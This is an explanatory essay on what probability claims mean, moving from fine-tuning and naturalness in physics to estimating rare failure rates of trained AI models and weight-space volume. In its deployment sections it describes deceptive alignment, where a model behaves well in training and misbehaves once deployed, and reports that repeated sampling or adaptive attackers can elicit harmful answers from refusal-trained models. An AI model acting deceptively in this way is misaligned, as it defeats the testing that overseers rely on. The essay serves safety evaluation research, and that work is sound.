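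Wells (2018), in *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism*, uses the toy case to show that a supposedly fine-tuned result can be more likely than an equally precise result that nobody would call fine-tuned. When x and y are independent, the density of their difference z = x − y is 1 − |z|, which is highest at zero. A difference within 0.001 of zero therefore has a probability of about 0.002, twice that of a difference within 0.001 of 0.5.

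As with the coin sequences, we need a reason to single out one small region before looking. Wells suggests that zero is special for the Higgs boson because it separates theories in which a certain symmetry breaks from theories in which it doesn't, so a value close to zero is close to a physical boundary. For the toy numbers, the choice of zero is arbitrary.

A near-cancellation can be improbable even if the numbers aren't uniformly distributed. If the density over the square never exceeds M, the probability of landing in the strip is at most about 0.002M, or 2% when M is 10. For a cancellation to 32 digits, the strip is so thin that the density would have to reach about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> somewhere to give it even a 1% chance. Wells accepts that the true distribution might have such a peak, but he thinks a deeper principle, not yet known, would then explain it.

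The probability of a tiny difference between x and y depends on the choice of variable, as it did with the cubes. Suppose that x and y are independent but uniform on a logarithmic scale, so that each is equally likely to fall in any of the 40 powers of ten between 10<sup>−40</sup> and 1. Each then has a one in five chance of being below 10<sup>−32</sup>, so both are that small 4% of the time, and so is their difference. A tiny difference is no longer especially improbable, but it usually arises because both numbers are tiny, without any delicate cancellation. The probability that x and y agree to within a thousandth of the larger one is 1/1,000 when they are uniform, and it falls to about 1/46,000 on the logarithmic scale. A close match between two large, unrelated terms is improbable under a wide range of distributions, which is a narrower claim than that small masses are improbable.

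Claims about the size of a single constant are much more fragile. The strength of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, depends on the energy at which it is measured. Wells supposes that at 10<sup>15</sup> GeV the number describing it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.6. He then works out its distribution at about 91 GeV, where it can be as high as about 3.5. His formula puts half of the probability below about 0.35, in the lowest tenth of the range. A uniform distribution at the lower energy would have given that tenth a probability of only 10%. Both distributions describe the same force, and physics doesn't determine the energy at which the distribution should be uniform.

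The argument about the strip also assumes that the constants could have been different. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (2025) makes this assumption openly. It takes a theory's parameters to come from some distribution and argues that, if the density doesn't vary wildly, smaller and smaller regions must become less and less probable. Someone who thinks the constants simply have the values they have will reject the first step. For that person, the "distribution" puts all its probability on one point, so its density has no upper limit.

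Wells shows that if nobody may assign any probabilities to a theory's parameters, as this position holds, then an experiment that rules out 99% of the possible values leaves the theory as plausible as before, provided that one value survives. The collider's failure to find supersymmetry would then not have made it any less plausible, but hardly any physicist reasons this way. Wells prefers the moderate view that most apparently fine-tuned theories will turn out to have a deeper explanation, although a few may be accidents.

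This is a good reply to Hossenfelder, but it works only if the probabilities are degrees of belief. Before the collider started up, a physicist could be unsure of the masses of the supersymmetric particles without thinking that anything had drawn them at random. Having only one universe rules out a frequency, but not this kind of uncertainty. Hossenfelder can still ask why anyone else should share the physicist's starting beliefs. Her argument is therefore much better at showing that claims of improbability about constants are unjustified than that they have no content.

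### Sensitivity without probability

The philosopher Porter Williams thinks that naturalness was never mainly about probability. In *Two Notions of Naturalness*, he separates the statistical idea from an older one he calls the autonomy of scales. This is the expectation that what happens at low energies shouldn't depend on the exact details at much higher energies. For example, engineers can calculate how a bridge will bend without knowing much about atomic nuclei. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft appealed to similar experience with solid matter when he introduced his version of naturalness.

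Physicists can measure sensitivity without using a distribution. Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed the best-known measure, which asks by what percentage an observable quantity M changes when a parameter α changes by 1%. For very small changes, this is

Δ = |(α/M) × (∂M/∂α)|

They called a theory natural if Δ was below 10 for all its parameters. In the toy case, if x = 0.8 and y = 0.799, their difference is 0.001 and Δ for x is 0.8/0.001, or 800. Raising x by an eighth of 1% doubles the difference. This follows from the subtraction alone, however x and y got their values.

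Probability entered the dispute when physicists tried to improve the measure. If M equals α<sup>n</sup>, then Δ equals n for every value of α, so a high power looks fine-tuned even though no value of α is special. In 1995, Greg Anderson and Diego Castaño proposed dividing Δ by its average over the possible values of α, to pick out values that are *unusually* sensitive. But an average requires a distribution, and they acknowledged that their choice of one was partly arbitrary. Williams traces the statistical notion of naturalness to this change. He argues that physicists who now hope to rescue naturalness by appealing to a multitude of universes are using the name for something other than the original idea.

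Williams concedes that the mathematics physicists use to connect different energy scales doesn't strictly support the original idea. It shows that the effects of very heavy particles can be absorbed into the constants of the low-energy theory, but it doesn't limit how sensitive those constants may be. He thinks that unnatural theories conflict with the spirit of this result without contradicting it. The measure of fine-tuning also depends on how one describes a theory. Wells shows that we can always find functions of the observable quantities that, used in their place, give a fine-tuning of exactly 1.

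Hossenfelder agrees that the Higgs mass is sensitive in this way but denies that a less sensitive theory is more likely to be true. Williams supports his expectation partly by pointing out that, leaving aside the cosmological constant, every constant in the Standard Model except the Higgs mass is natural. He also cites three past cases in which the expectation led to a correct prediction or could have. Hossenfelder replies that in two of the three, physicists noticed the naturalness problem only after finding the new particles. This disagreement is about how often a rule of thumb has worked, and it doesn't involve a distribution over the constants. The claim of sensitivity has a definite meaning without a distribution, but it isn't a claim that anything is improbable.

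*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It accepts that naturalness is ill-defined as a claim of improbability, because an observer inside the universe cannot justify a prior over the universe's parameters. But it says that Hossenfelder goes too far in discarding the whole idea, since part of it does not depend on probabilities.

### Constants that permit life

Other fine-tuning arguments start from the existence of life. According to a much-quoted estimate by Stephen Hawking, the universe would have collapsed long ago if, one second after the Big Bang, it had been expanding more slowly by one part in 10<sup>17</sup>. Hossenfelder leaves these arguments aside because she thinks they rest on a different logic, but critics have also complained that these arguments lack probability distributions.

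In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli (2025) defends fine-tuning arguments. He starts from the finding that life requires physical constants within a very narrow range, and that ours fall inside it. He argues that this match is far more probable if something other than chance explains it than if the constants took their values purely by chance. The alternatives to chance include a multitude of universes, a designer, and some future physical theory that would fix the constants. He concludes that the match calls for an explanation, but does not say which of these is right.

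He insists that this doesn't require precise probabilities, only that one be much higher than the other. That is reasonable, and one side of the comparison does need very little. Suppose that explanations which make the match certain deserve only a thousandth of the credence we give to all the alternatives to chance. The match then has a probability of at least 1/1,000 if chance is false. That is 100 trillion times higher than 10<sup>−17</sup>, and calculating it requires no knowledge of designers or future physics.

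Hawking's "one part in 10<sup>17</sup>" is the width of a range and becomes a probability only given a distribution. If the distribution of initial expansion rates is broad and smooth, the probability of the match is tiny, but if it has a sharp peak within that range, the match might be likely. Fumagalli can reply that a physical law responsible for such a peak would itself be an alternative to chance. This reply makes his comparison easier to defend but his conclusion more modest, because calling for an explanation may then amount to expecting physicists to find a deeper law.

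It also leaves out people who don't think that the constants came from any process. Norton, for example, holds that some things just are the way they are. Fumagalli replies that the probabilities in these arguments are best read as degrees of support, which measure how strongly we should have expected the match. On that reading, even a brute fact can be more or less expected. But degrees of support must still add up to 1, and it is hard to see how they could if the constants could have been any size.

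### Constants with no upper limit

Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup raised this objection in 2001. As Fumagalli reports it, many constants seem to have no upper limit on their possible values, and a uniform distribution over an infinite range can't total 1, as we saw with the positive integers. Philosophers call this the normalizability problem, because a distribution is normalized when its total is 1.

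Some critics add that every finite range is equally narrow compared with an infinite one. If life could exist with a constant anywhere between 1 and a billion, that range would still be a negligible fraction of all positive numbers. The discovery that the actual range is narrow, which impressed physicists, would then make no difference to the argument.

One answer is to limit the range of possible values. Fumagalli cites the astrophysicist Luke Barnes, who points out that the standard theories are mathematically well defined only up to the Planck scale, so it makes no sense to ask what they predict beyond it. This gives a finite range, and the values that permit life occupy a very small part of it. But the Planck scale limits where the present theories work, and the constants might have had values that only some other theory could describe. Even within the finite range, somebody still has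 to choose a distribution.

Another answer is to use infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Each possible value can then have an infinitesimal probability without the total exceeding 1. This keeps the claim that the match is improbable, but it doesn't answer the critics' second complaint. If every finite range has an infinitesimal probability, so does the range from 1 to a billion, and every constant will look fine-tuned however wide its range. Fumagalli replies, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, that a narrower range still favours the alternatives to chance more strongly than a wider one.

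He also notes that McGrew has since acknowledged that similar worries affect much accepted work in cosmology and statistical mechanics, so they can't alone justify dismissing fine-tuning arguments. That is fair, but in statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat and gases from the motion of molecules, physicists can check a proposed distribution against many gases.

The simplest answer is to stop requiring the distribution to be uniform. Plenty of ordinary distributions cover all the positive numbers and still total 1. The exponential distribution is one example: its density is highest at zero and falls by the same proportion with each equal step. Suppose we know that a constant has an exponential distribution but have no idea of its mean m. The probability that the constant falls between a and 1.01a is

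e<sup>−a/m</sup> − e<sup>−1.01a/m</sup>

which is greatest when m is close to a, and even then is only about 0.0037. Whatever the mean, then, and wherever the life-permitting range lies, a range only 1% wide has a probability below 0.4%. The calculation doesn't need an upper limit on the constant. It does need a reason to consider only exponential distributions, because one that was concentrated inside the life-permitting range could make the same outcome almost certain.

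## How rare are the inputs on which a trained model fails?

Claims about how often a trained AI model fails are much easier to test than claims about how improbable the physical constants are, because anyone with the model can run it on another million inputs, while physicists have only one set of constants to observe. Anyone who claims a failure rate still has to say which distribution the inputs are drawn from.

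Training sets a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds, and once training stops the weights stay fixed. Suppose the model always gives the same response to the same input. Let f(x) be 1 if it fails on the input x and 0 if it doesn't, and let the input distribution D give each x a probability D(x). The failure probability is the total probability of the inputs that make the model fail:

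P(failure) = Σ D(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Language models, which generate text, usually pick their words partly at random. For them f(x) is the probability of a failure when the input is x, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

A failure probability depends on both the model f and the input distribution D. A calculator program that fails only on numbers with more than 20 digits has a failure probability of practically zero on shopping receipts and 1 on 25-digit numbers.

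Whether further training makes a network more reliable can also depend on the input distribution. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognizes handwritten digits, randomly changed every pixel in its input pictures by up to a set amount, and estimated the probability that its answer would change. Each amount gave a different input distribution. They then trained the network further to resist changes of up to 0.1, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. The failure probability fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 rounds of this training.

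### The limits of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to draw inputs from D, run the model on each, and report the fraction that fail. Suppose a million inputs produce no failures. A model with a failure probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> would get this result 99.99% of the time, and a model with a failure probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> would get it almost every time. Because the result is nearly as likely for either model, by Bayes's rule it barely changes the odds between them. By the rule of three, it supports only an upper limit of about three in a million on the failure probability.

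For a service that handles a billion queries a day, a failure probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> means an average of one failure every ten days, while 10<sup>−20</sup> means one about every 270 million years.

In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) measure the difficulty of estimating a small probability p by relative error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p. For a single random draw it is √((1 − p)/p), and averaging n independent draws divides it by √n. Getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 100/p draws. If p is 10<sup>−10</sup>, that is a trillion draws. If p is 10<sup>−20</sup>, it is 10<sup>22</sup>, which would take more than 300 million years at a million draws a second.

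A faster method has to use something besides the record of passes and failures.

### Importance sampling

One option is to draw from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and then correct for the change. If x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, then

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The left side is the failure probability. The right side is an average over draws from q, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, a failure on an input that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p counts as 1/1000.

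Suppose the inputs are strings of ten random digits and a model fails only on ten sevens. Its failure probability is 10<sup>−10</sup>. Suppose we instead draw from a distribution in which each digit is a seven with probability 0.9 and the other nine digits share the remaining 0.1 equally. About 35% of the strings will then be all sevens. We give each of these a weight of (0.1/0.9)<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.9 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, to correct for drawing it more often, and 35% of that weight is 10<sup>−10</sup>. A thousand draws estimate the failure probability with a relative error of about 4%, while plain sampling would need trillions of draws to be as accurate.

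The new distribution must give some probability to every failing input that had any under the old one, or the estimate will be too low on average. In practice, it must give them a substantial probability. If the model also fails on ten threes, its failure probability doubles to 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. But ten threes come up only about once in 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> draws from the new distribution, so a thousand draws will almost certainly miss them and still give an estimate of 10<sup>−10</sup>, with no sign of the error. If ten threes did come up once, that draw would have a weight of 3.5 billion, and the estimated probability would be about 3.5 million. Bai and colleagues warn of the same problem when failing inputs form two separate groups and the new distribution is centred on only one of them.

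Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this estimation problem in language models, which read text as tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and score every possible next token. They asked how often a particular target token would get the highest score, and tried two ways of choosing the new distribution. The first adjusts each position in the input separately, giving more probability to tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score, so it can pick up combinations of tokens that matter only together.

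Both versions have to find inputs that fail, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a given string, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that string as zero. But we can easily estimate it as 2<sup>−256</sup>, or about 10<sup>−77</sup>, by treating the output as random.

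### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton estimate the probability of failures that nobody can find by using the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Their main method runs the model on n random inputs and collects the activations from just before the model computes its scores. It splits each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and the other containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, including parts from different inputs, and counts how many of the n² combinations would give the target token the highest score. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, so the method can estimate probabilities much smaller than 1 in 65,536.

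The method assumes that the two parts of an input are independent, so that a part from one input could just as easily have occurred with a part from another. The split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is weaker. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b is 1 when a is 0 and otherwise 0. Then a and b are uncorrelated, but they are never both 1, so a model that fails only when a + b = 2 never fails. Since a and b are each 1 a third of the time, treating them as independent gives a failure probability of 1/9.

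The savings also depend on both parts contributing about equally to the failure. If they do, and both contributions follow bell curves, the method needs roughly 1/√p inputs instead of 1/p, or 100,000 inputs for a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup>. If the failure depends on only one part, pairing that part with different versions of the other saves nothing.

Wu and Hilton also tried a cruder method. They fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and used it to estimate the probability that the gap is zero. This method has the same weakness as the bankers' estimates of 25-sigma losses, because it estimates the far tail from a curve that fits the middle of the data.

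They are interested in activation methods partly because developers might train a model to lower its own estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, that would amount to searching for failures and training on them, which developers already do. An estimate from activations might help with failures that no search has found. I worry that such training could lower the estimate by breaking the independence assumption, without making failures less likely.

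### Multilevel splitting

A tiny probability can also be the product of several moderate ones. Multilevel splitting needs a score s(x) for how close an input comes to causing a failure, with a failure whenever the score is 0 or more. Take a rising series of levels L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and so on, up to L<sub>K</sub> = 0. An input that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

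P(failure) = P(s ≥ L<sub>1</sub>) × P(s ≥ L<sub>2</sub> | s ≥ L<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(s ≥ L<sub>K</sub> | s ≥ L<sub>K−1</sub>)

where the bar means "given that". Ten steps with a probability of 1/10 each make 10<sup>−10</sup>, and a few thousand samples are plenty for estimating 1/10.

Webb and colleagues start with 10,000 inputs drawn from D and set L<sub>1</sub> so that the top tenth reach it. They keep only that tenth and copy them until they have 10,000 inputs again. Then they make random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it below the level, so that the copies spread out over the inputs above it. The top tenth of these determine the next level, and the process repeats until the level reaches 0. If failure is impossible, the level never reaches 0, so they stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero.

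They tested the method on a small network that takes in six numbers and predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with a list of 500 properties, and exact methods showed that it violates 172 of them on some inputs. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found no violations of the eight properties that the network violates most rarely, so the network would have looked perfect on all eight. Splitting found violations of all 172. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for plain sampling.

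Splitting works well if the score rises gradually as an input approaches failure. For example, we could score the ten-digit strings by their number of sevens. The hardest step, from at least nine sevens to ten, then has a probability of 1/91. If the only score available is whether the model failed, there are no intermediate levels, and splitting is no better than plain sampling. A model that misbehaves only when it reads an exact password might have no gradual score, unless something in its activations changed as the input got closer to the password.

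### Tests on small language models

To compare estimators, Wu and Hilton needed probabilities too small to find by plain sampling with few model runs, but large enough to measure with many. They used three small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) with one, two and four layers, and inputs from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, scraps of Python code, and English words in random order. For each model and distribution, they ran 2<sup>32</sup> random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. Each estimator was limited to roughly 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, runs of the model.

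They scored an estimate e of a true probability p with the loss p/e − ln(p/e) − 1. A perfect estimate has a loss of zero, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

Both kinds of importance sampling did better than the pairing of activations, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely improved on the baseline used in place of plain sampling, which gave every token the same well-chosen estimate. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, adjusting each position separately worked better on the one-layer model, and the random walk worked better on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on how tokens interact.

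Even the best method, the random walk, wasn't very accurate. Its average loss on the four-layer model was 1.48, slightly worse than if every estimate had been ten times too high. Giving every token the same estimate had an average loss of 2.62, the same as if every estimate had been about 36 times too high.

This ranking also depends on a correction. Importance sampling often returned zero, and the loss for an estimate of zero is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula. For each token, they fitted the formula to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in real use.

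Parulekar and Liu explain that the estimates collapse to zero because importance sampling searches through text and often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens. Their method instead applies multilevel splitting to activations, which vary continuously, so it doesn't need to find any text. They fit a distribution to the activations from 65,536 random inputs, then move a population of 2,000 activations, level by level, towards values that would make the model output the target token.

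They reran the comparison without Wu and Hilton's correction, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. A setting controls how much more this loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. The table gives average losses on the four-layer model, and these can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, with correction | Parulekar and Liu, equal penalties | Parulekar and Liu, heavier penalty for underestimates |
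|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Pairing activations | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting on activations | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

Without the correction, importance sampling drops from first place to last. The size of its losses depends heavily on the penalty Parulekar and Liu set for an estimate of zero.

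Splitting does best on this model when underestimates and overestimates are penalized about equally. It also does best on the one-layer model and roughly ties with pairing on the two-layer model. The heavier setting penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold overestimate, and pairing then does best on all three models because its estimates tend to be too high.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that errs on the high side. That seems reasonable, but the auditor could also multiply the less biased estimate by a safety factor, which would make the size of the margin explicit. The factor would have to be large, because when Parulekar and Liu repeated their runs, the splitting method's errors varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, depending on the model and distribution.

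The smallest "true" probabilities are themselves uncertain. A token with a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> ranks first only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat pairing under equal penalties.

Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the failure probability under a distribution they fitted to the activations, which may differ from the real one, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. The tails matter most, as they did for the hedge funds. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, fitting bell curves made 11 of the 12 estimates at least a thousand times too low. With the fat-tailed distribution they normally use, only one estimate was that low.

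The failures in these tests are very different from the ones people worry about. A "failure" here is a single output token, and every input is a jumble of independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton point out that the definition could be broader. "The model writes buggy code" could mean, for example, that a second model finds a bug when asked to check the code. But the probability would still be relative to an input distribution, and nobody can write down that distribution for a model in public use.

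### The inputs a model meets in use

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a program receives in use its operational profile. If testers draw their inputs from a different distribution, the failure probability they estimate may not match the rate of failure users experience.

Even with the right profile, some failure rates are too low to verify by testing. Software for systems such as aircraft controls may be required to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that nobody could show by testing that a program was that reliable.

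Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by Bayesian reasoning. If we start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and a program then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). So after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Applied to queries instead of hours, the formula gives a model that has answered a million queries without failing only about one chance in 1,000 of answering the next billion without failing. Treating all failure rates as equally likely is as open to dispute as treating all side lengths as equally likely in the cube factory. But with the same test results, only a different prior can give a much better figure.

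The operational profile of a language model is also unusually hard to specify. People find new uses for the model after its release, and other companies build it into products that its developers never tested. Records of what early users asked can help, but they don't cover what people will ask next year.

Wu and Hilton suggest dealing with an unknown profile by testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet. They are concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model might use clues about whether it is still in training to behave well during training and misbehave once people are using it. Such a distribution would include the inputs that trigger the misbehaviour, although each might have only a tiny probability.

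Telling 10<sup>−10</sup> from 10<sup>−20</sup> is essential here. Suppose that no input is more than 10<sup>12</sup> times as likely in use as in the broad distribution. If the failure probability in the broad distribution is 10<sup>−20</sup>, the density-ratio bound guarantees that it is at most 10<sup>−8</sup> in use, but if it is 10<sup>−10</sup>, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of failure would have to be very demanding, or the model might meet it by accident somewhere in such a vast range of inputs.

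### Failures at the scale of real use

Even a very low failure probability can produce many failures. A model that fails with probability 10<sup>−7</sup> per query will fail 100 times on average in 10<sup>9</sup> queries. That average holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the probability of no failures is about e<sup>−100</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. If they cluster, for example because a news story prompts thousands of people to ask the same awkward question, there could be long stretches without failures and then many at once.

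Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before release. A model picks its words partly at random, so a query that it answers safely almost every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, which is f(x) in the formula for failure probability. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is more likely to contain such queries.

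The method estimates how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of largest and smallest values, suggests that under fairly general conditions −ln Q(n) should shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For instance, if Q(100) is e<sup>−16</sup> and Q(1,000) is e<sup>−12</sup>, the factor is 3/4, so Q(10,000) should be e<sup>−9</sup> and Q(100,000) should be e<sup>−6.75</sup>, or about 0.0012. The worst query in a test of 100 would then produce a harmful answer about once in nine million attempts, and the worst in a test of 100,000 about once in 850.

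Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in each test set. They had a language model write queries asking how to make dangerous substances, and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the value for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query. When someone is deciding whether to release a model, underestimating this value is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

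These are good results for an extrapolation across one to three powers of ten. But the "deployment" was another batch of queries from the same generator, so the test and deployment distributions were the same. Jones and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Their forecasts account for growth in the number of queries, but not for any difference between what users ask and what the generator wrote.

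Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate elicitation probabilities for individual queries. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the top-scoring token. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

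An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and there were so many answers that even rare mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time, would produce at least one apparent failure on 63% of the requests, even if the model never failed.

Since generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling, but over answers instead of inputs. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each harmful answer in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. This matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10<sup>−4</sup>.

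They also found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Even an accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another user's wording. Calculating an overall failure probability from the probabilities for single queries still requires a distribution over what people ask and how they word it.

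Angell and colleagues illustrate the problem of scale with a million queries a day, each having a 10<sup>−6</sup> probability of producing a harmful output. The average is then one harmful output a day, but by their formula at least one is nearly certain. If the queries are independent, the probability of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none. Multiplying the number of queries by the probability, as they do, is a good approximation only when the result is much smaller than 1.

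### When an adversary chooses the inputs

All these figures are averages over inputs chosen without regard to whether the model will fail on them. An adversary looks for inputs that make it fail. The model that fails only on ten sevens has a failure probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> on random digits, but it fails every time for someone who knows to type ten sevens.

The same applies to models that sample their answers at random. Suppose ordinary users send the query with an elicitation probability of about 0.0012 once in 100,000 queries. It then adds only about 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to the failure probability, but an attacker who sends it 1,000 times has about a 69% chance of getting a harmful answer. Anthropic, where most of the forecasting study's researchers work, gives the example of a technique that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in the real world.

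Imprecise probability represents an adversary who can send any input with the set of all input distributions. The upper probability of failure is then the failure probability on the model's worst input. For a deterministic model, this is 1 if any input makes it fail and 0 otherwise.

A developer facing such an adversary needs a worst-case claim that no input in a stated set makes the model fail. This claim requires specifying the set, but not a probability distribution. If the claim is true, the probability of failure is zero under every distribution over that set.

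The converse doesn't hold. Webb and colleagues point out that failing inputs may occupy a region whose probability is zero under the input distribution, or too small for their method to detect. Each exact rod length in the first section likewise has probability zero, but someone with a good enough saw can aim for one. Webb and colleagues therefore say their measure may not suit cases with an effective adversary, where the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more.

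Worst-case claims are much harder to establish than averages. The exact methods that settled all 500 properties of the collision network don't scale to large networks. A looser method can certify that no alteration up to a given size will change a network's answer on a particular image. When Webb and colleagues tried it on their small digit-recognition network, it ran out of memory for alterations of up to 0.2, only a fifth of the range from black to white.

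Real attackers have limited time and knowledge, so it can make sense to put a distribution over what they will try. Jones and colleagues do something like this, but only for attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal changes the distribution with every attempt, so a forecast of failures based on the early attempts may be far too low.

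## How rare are the weight settings that would fail?

A failure probability describes a model whose weights are already fixed. Before training, a developer may also want to know how likely training is to produce a model that fails. This second probability is over the possible weight settings, and people easily confuse three distributions over them.

One distribution spreads probability evenly by volume over the space in which each weight is a coordinate. Another is the initialization distribution, from which the training program draws the starting weights, usually a bell curve or a uniform distribution over a small range. The last is the distribution of trained networks produced by training from random starting weights on examples in random order.

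These can give very different answers. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and it fits its training data only if w lies between −0.51 and −0.49, where it also works on new data, or between 0.7 and 0.9, where it fails on new data. Training moves w step by step in whichever direction lowers the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training data. Suppose the loss has a hump at 0.6, so that every start below 0.6 ends in the narrow range and every start above it ends in the wide one. Let the initialization distribution be a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

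| Distribution | Share of networks fitting the data that fail on new data |
|---|---|
| Volume, with w between −1 and 1 | 91% |
| Initialization, keeping only draws that fit the data | 56% |
| Trained networks | 2.3% |

The wide range has ten times the volume of the narrow one, but very few starts lie above 0.6. Predicting what training will produce requires knowing the share of starts above 0.6, which can't be worked out from the widths of the two ranges.

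Another problem with volume is that a weight can take any value, so even a tiny network has an infinite volume of settings. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points this out and therefore keeps every weight within 2/√W of zero, where W is the number of units in a layer. Those limits are a choice, and making them ten times wider would divide the probability of a fixed region by ten once for each weight, or by 10<sup>1,000,000</sup> for a network with a million weights.

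### The region around one network

Any exact setting of the weights has probability zero, as an exact rod length does, so we need a region around it. Local volume is the probability, under a chosen distribution over weights, of a region around one network where behaviour stays nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the change in behaviour by KL divergence. This is the average of ln(p/q) over outputs of the original network, where p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered networks give to an output. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats, roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. The region contains every setting that we can reach from the trained network in a straight line without crossing the cutoff.

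To estimate its size, they pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. If the network has n weights, the region's ordinary volume is

volume = B<sub>n</sub> × (average of r<sup>n</sup> over all directions)

where B<sub>n</sub> is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. In two dimensions B<sub>n</sub> is π, and for a circle the formula gives πr².

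The obvious estimate, an average over a hundred or so random directions, is far too small. Suppose the region is a stretched ball in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit from the centre along 500 of its axes and 100 units along the other 500. Its volume is B<sub>n</sub> × 100<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>1,000</sup> B<sub>n</sub>. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, so the short ones limit how far it goes before it reaches the boundary. Nearly every direction has an r of about 1.41, and 1.41<sup>1,000</sup> is only about 10<sup>150</sup>, so the estimate is about 850 powers of ten too small. It is still right on average, because a few directions lie close to the long axes and contribute enormous values, but no feasible sample would include one.

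Large overestimates are very unlikely. No estimate can be negative and their average equals the true volume, so at most one estimate in 10<sup>m</sup> can be 10<sup>m</sup> times too large. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat the larger of two estimates as the more accurate. They get larger estimates by importance sampling, favouring directions in which behaviour changes slowly. They find these directions using data that Adam, a popular training algorithm, already stores about how steeply the loss changes with each weight. They don't know how close the improved estimates are to the true volume.

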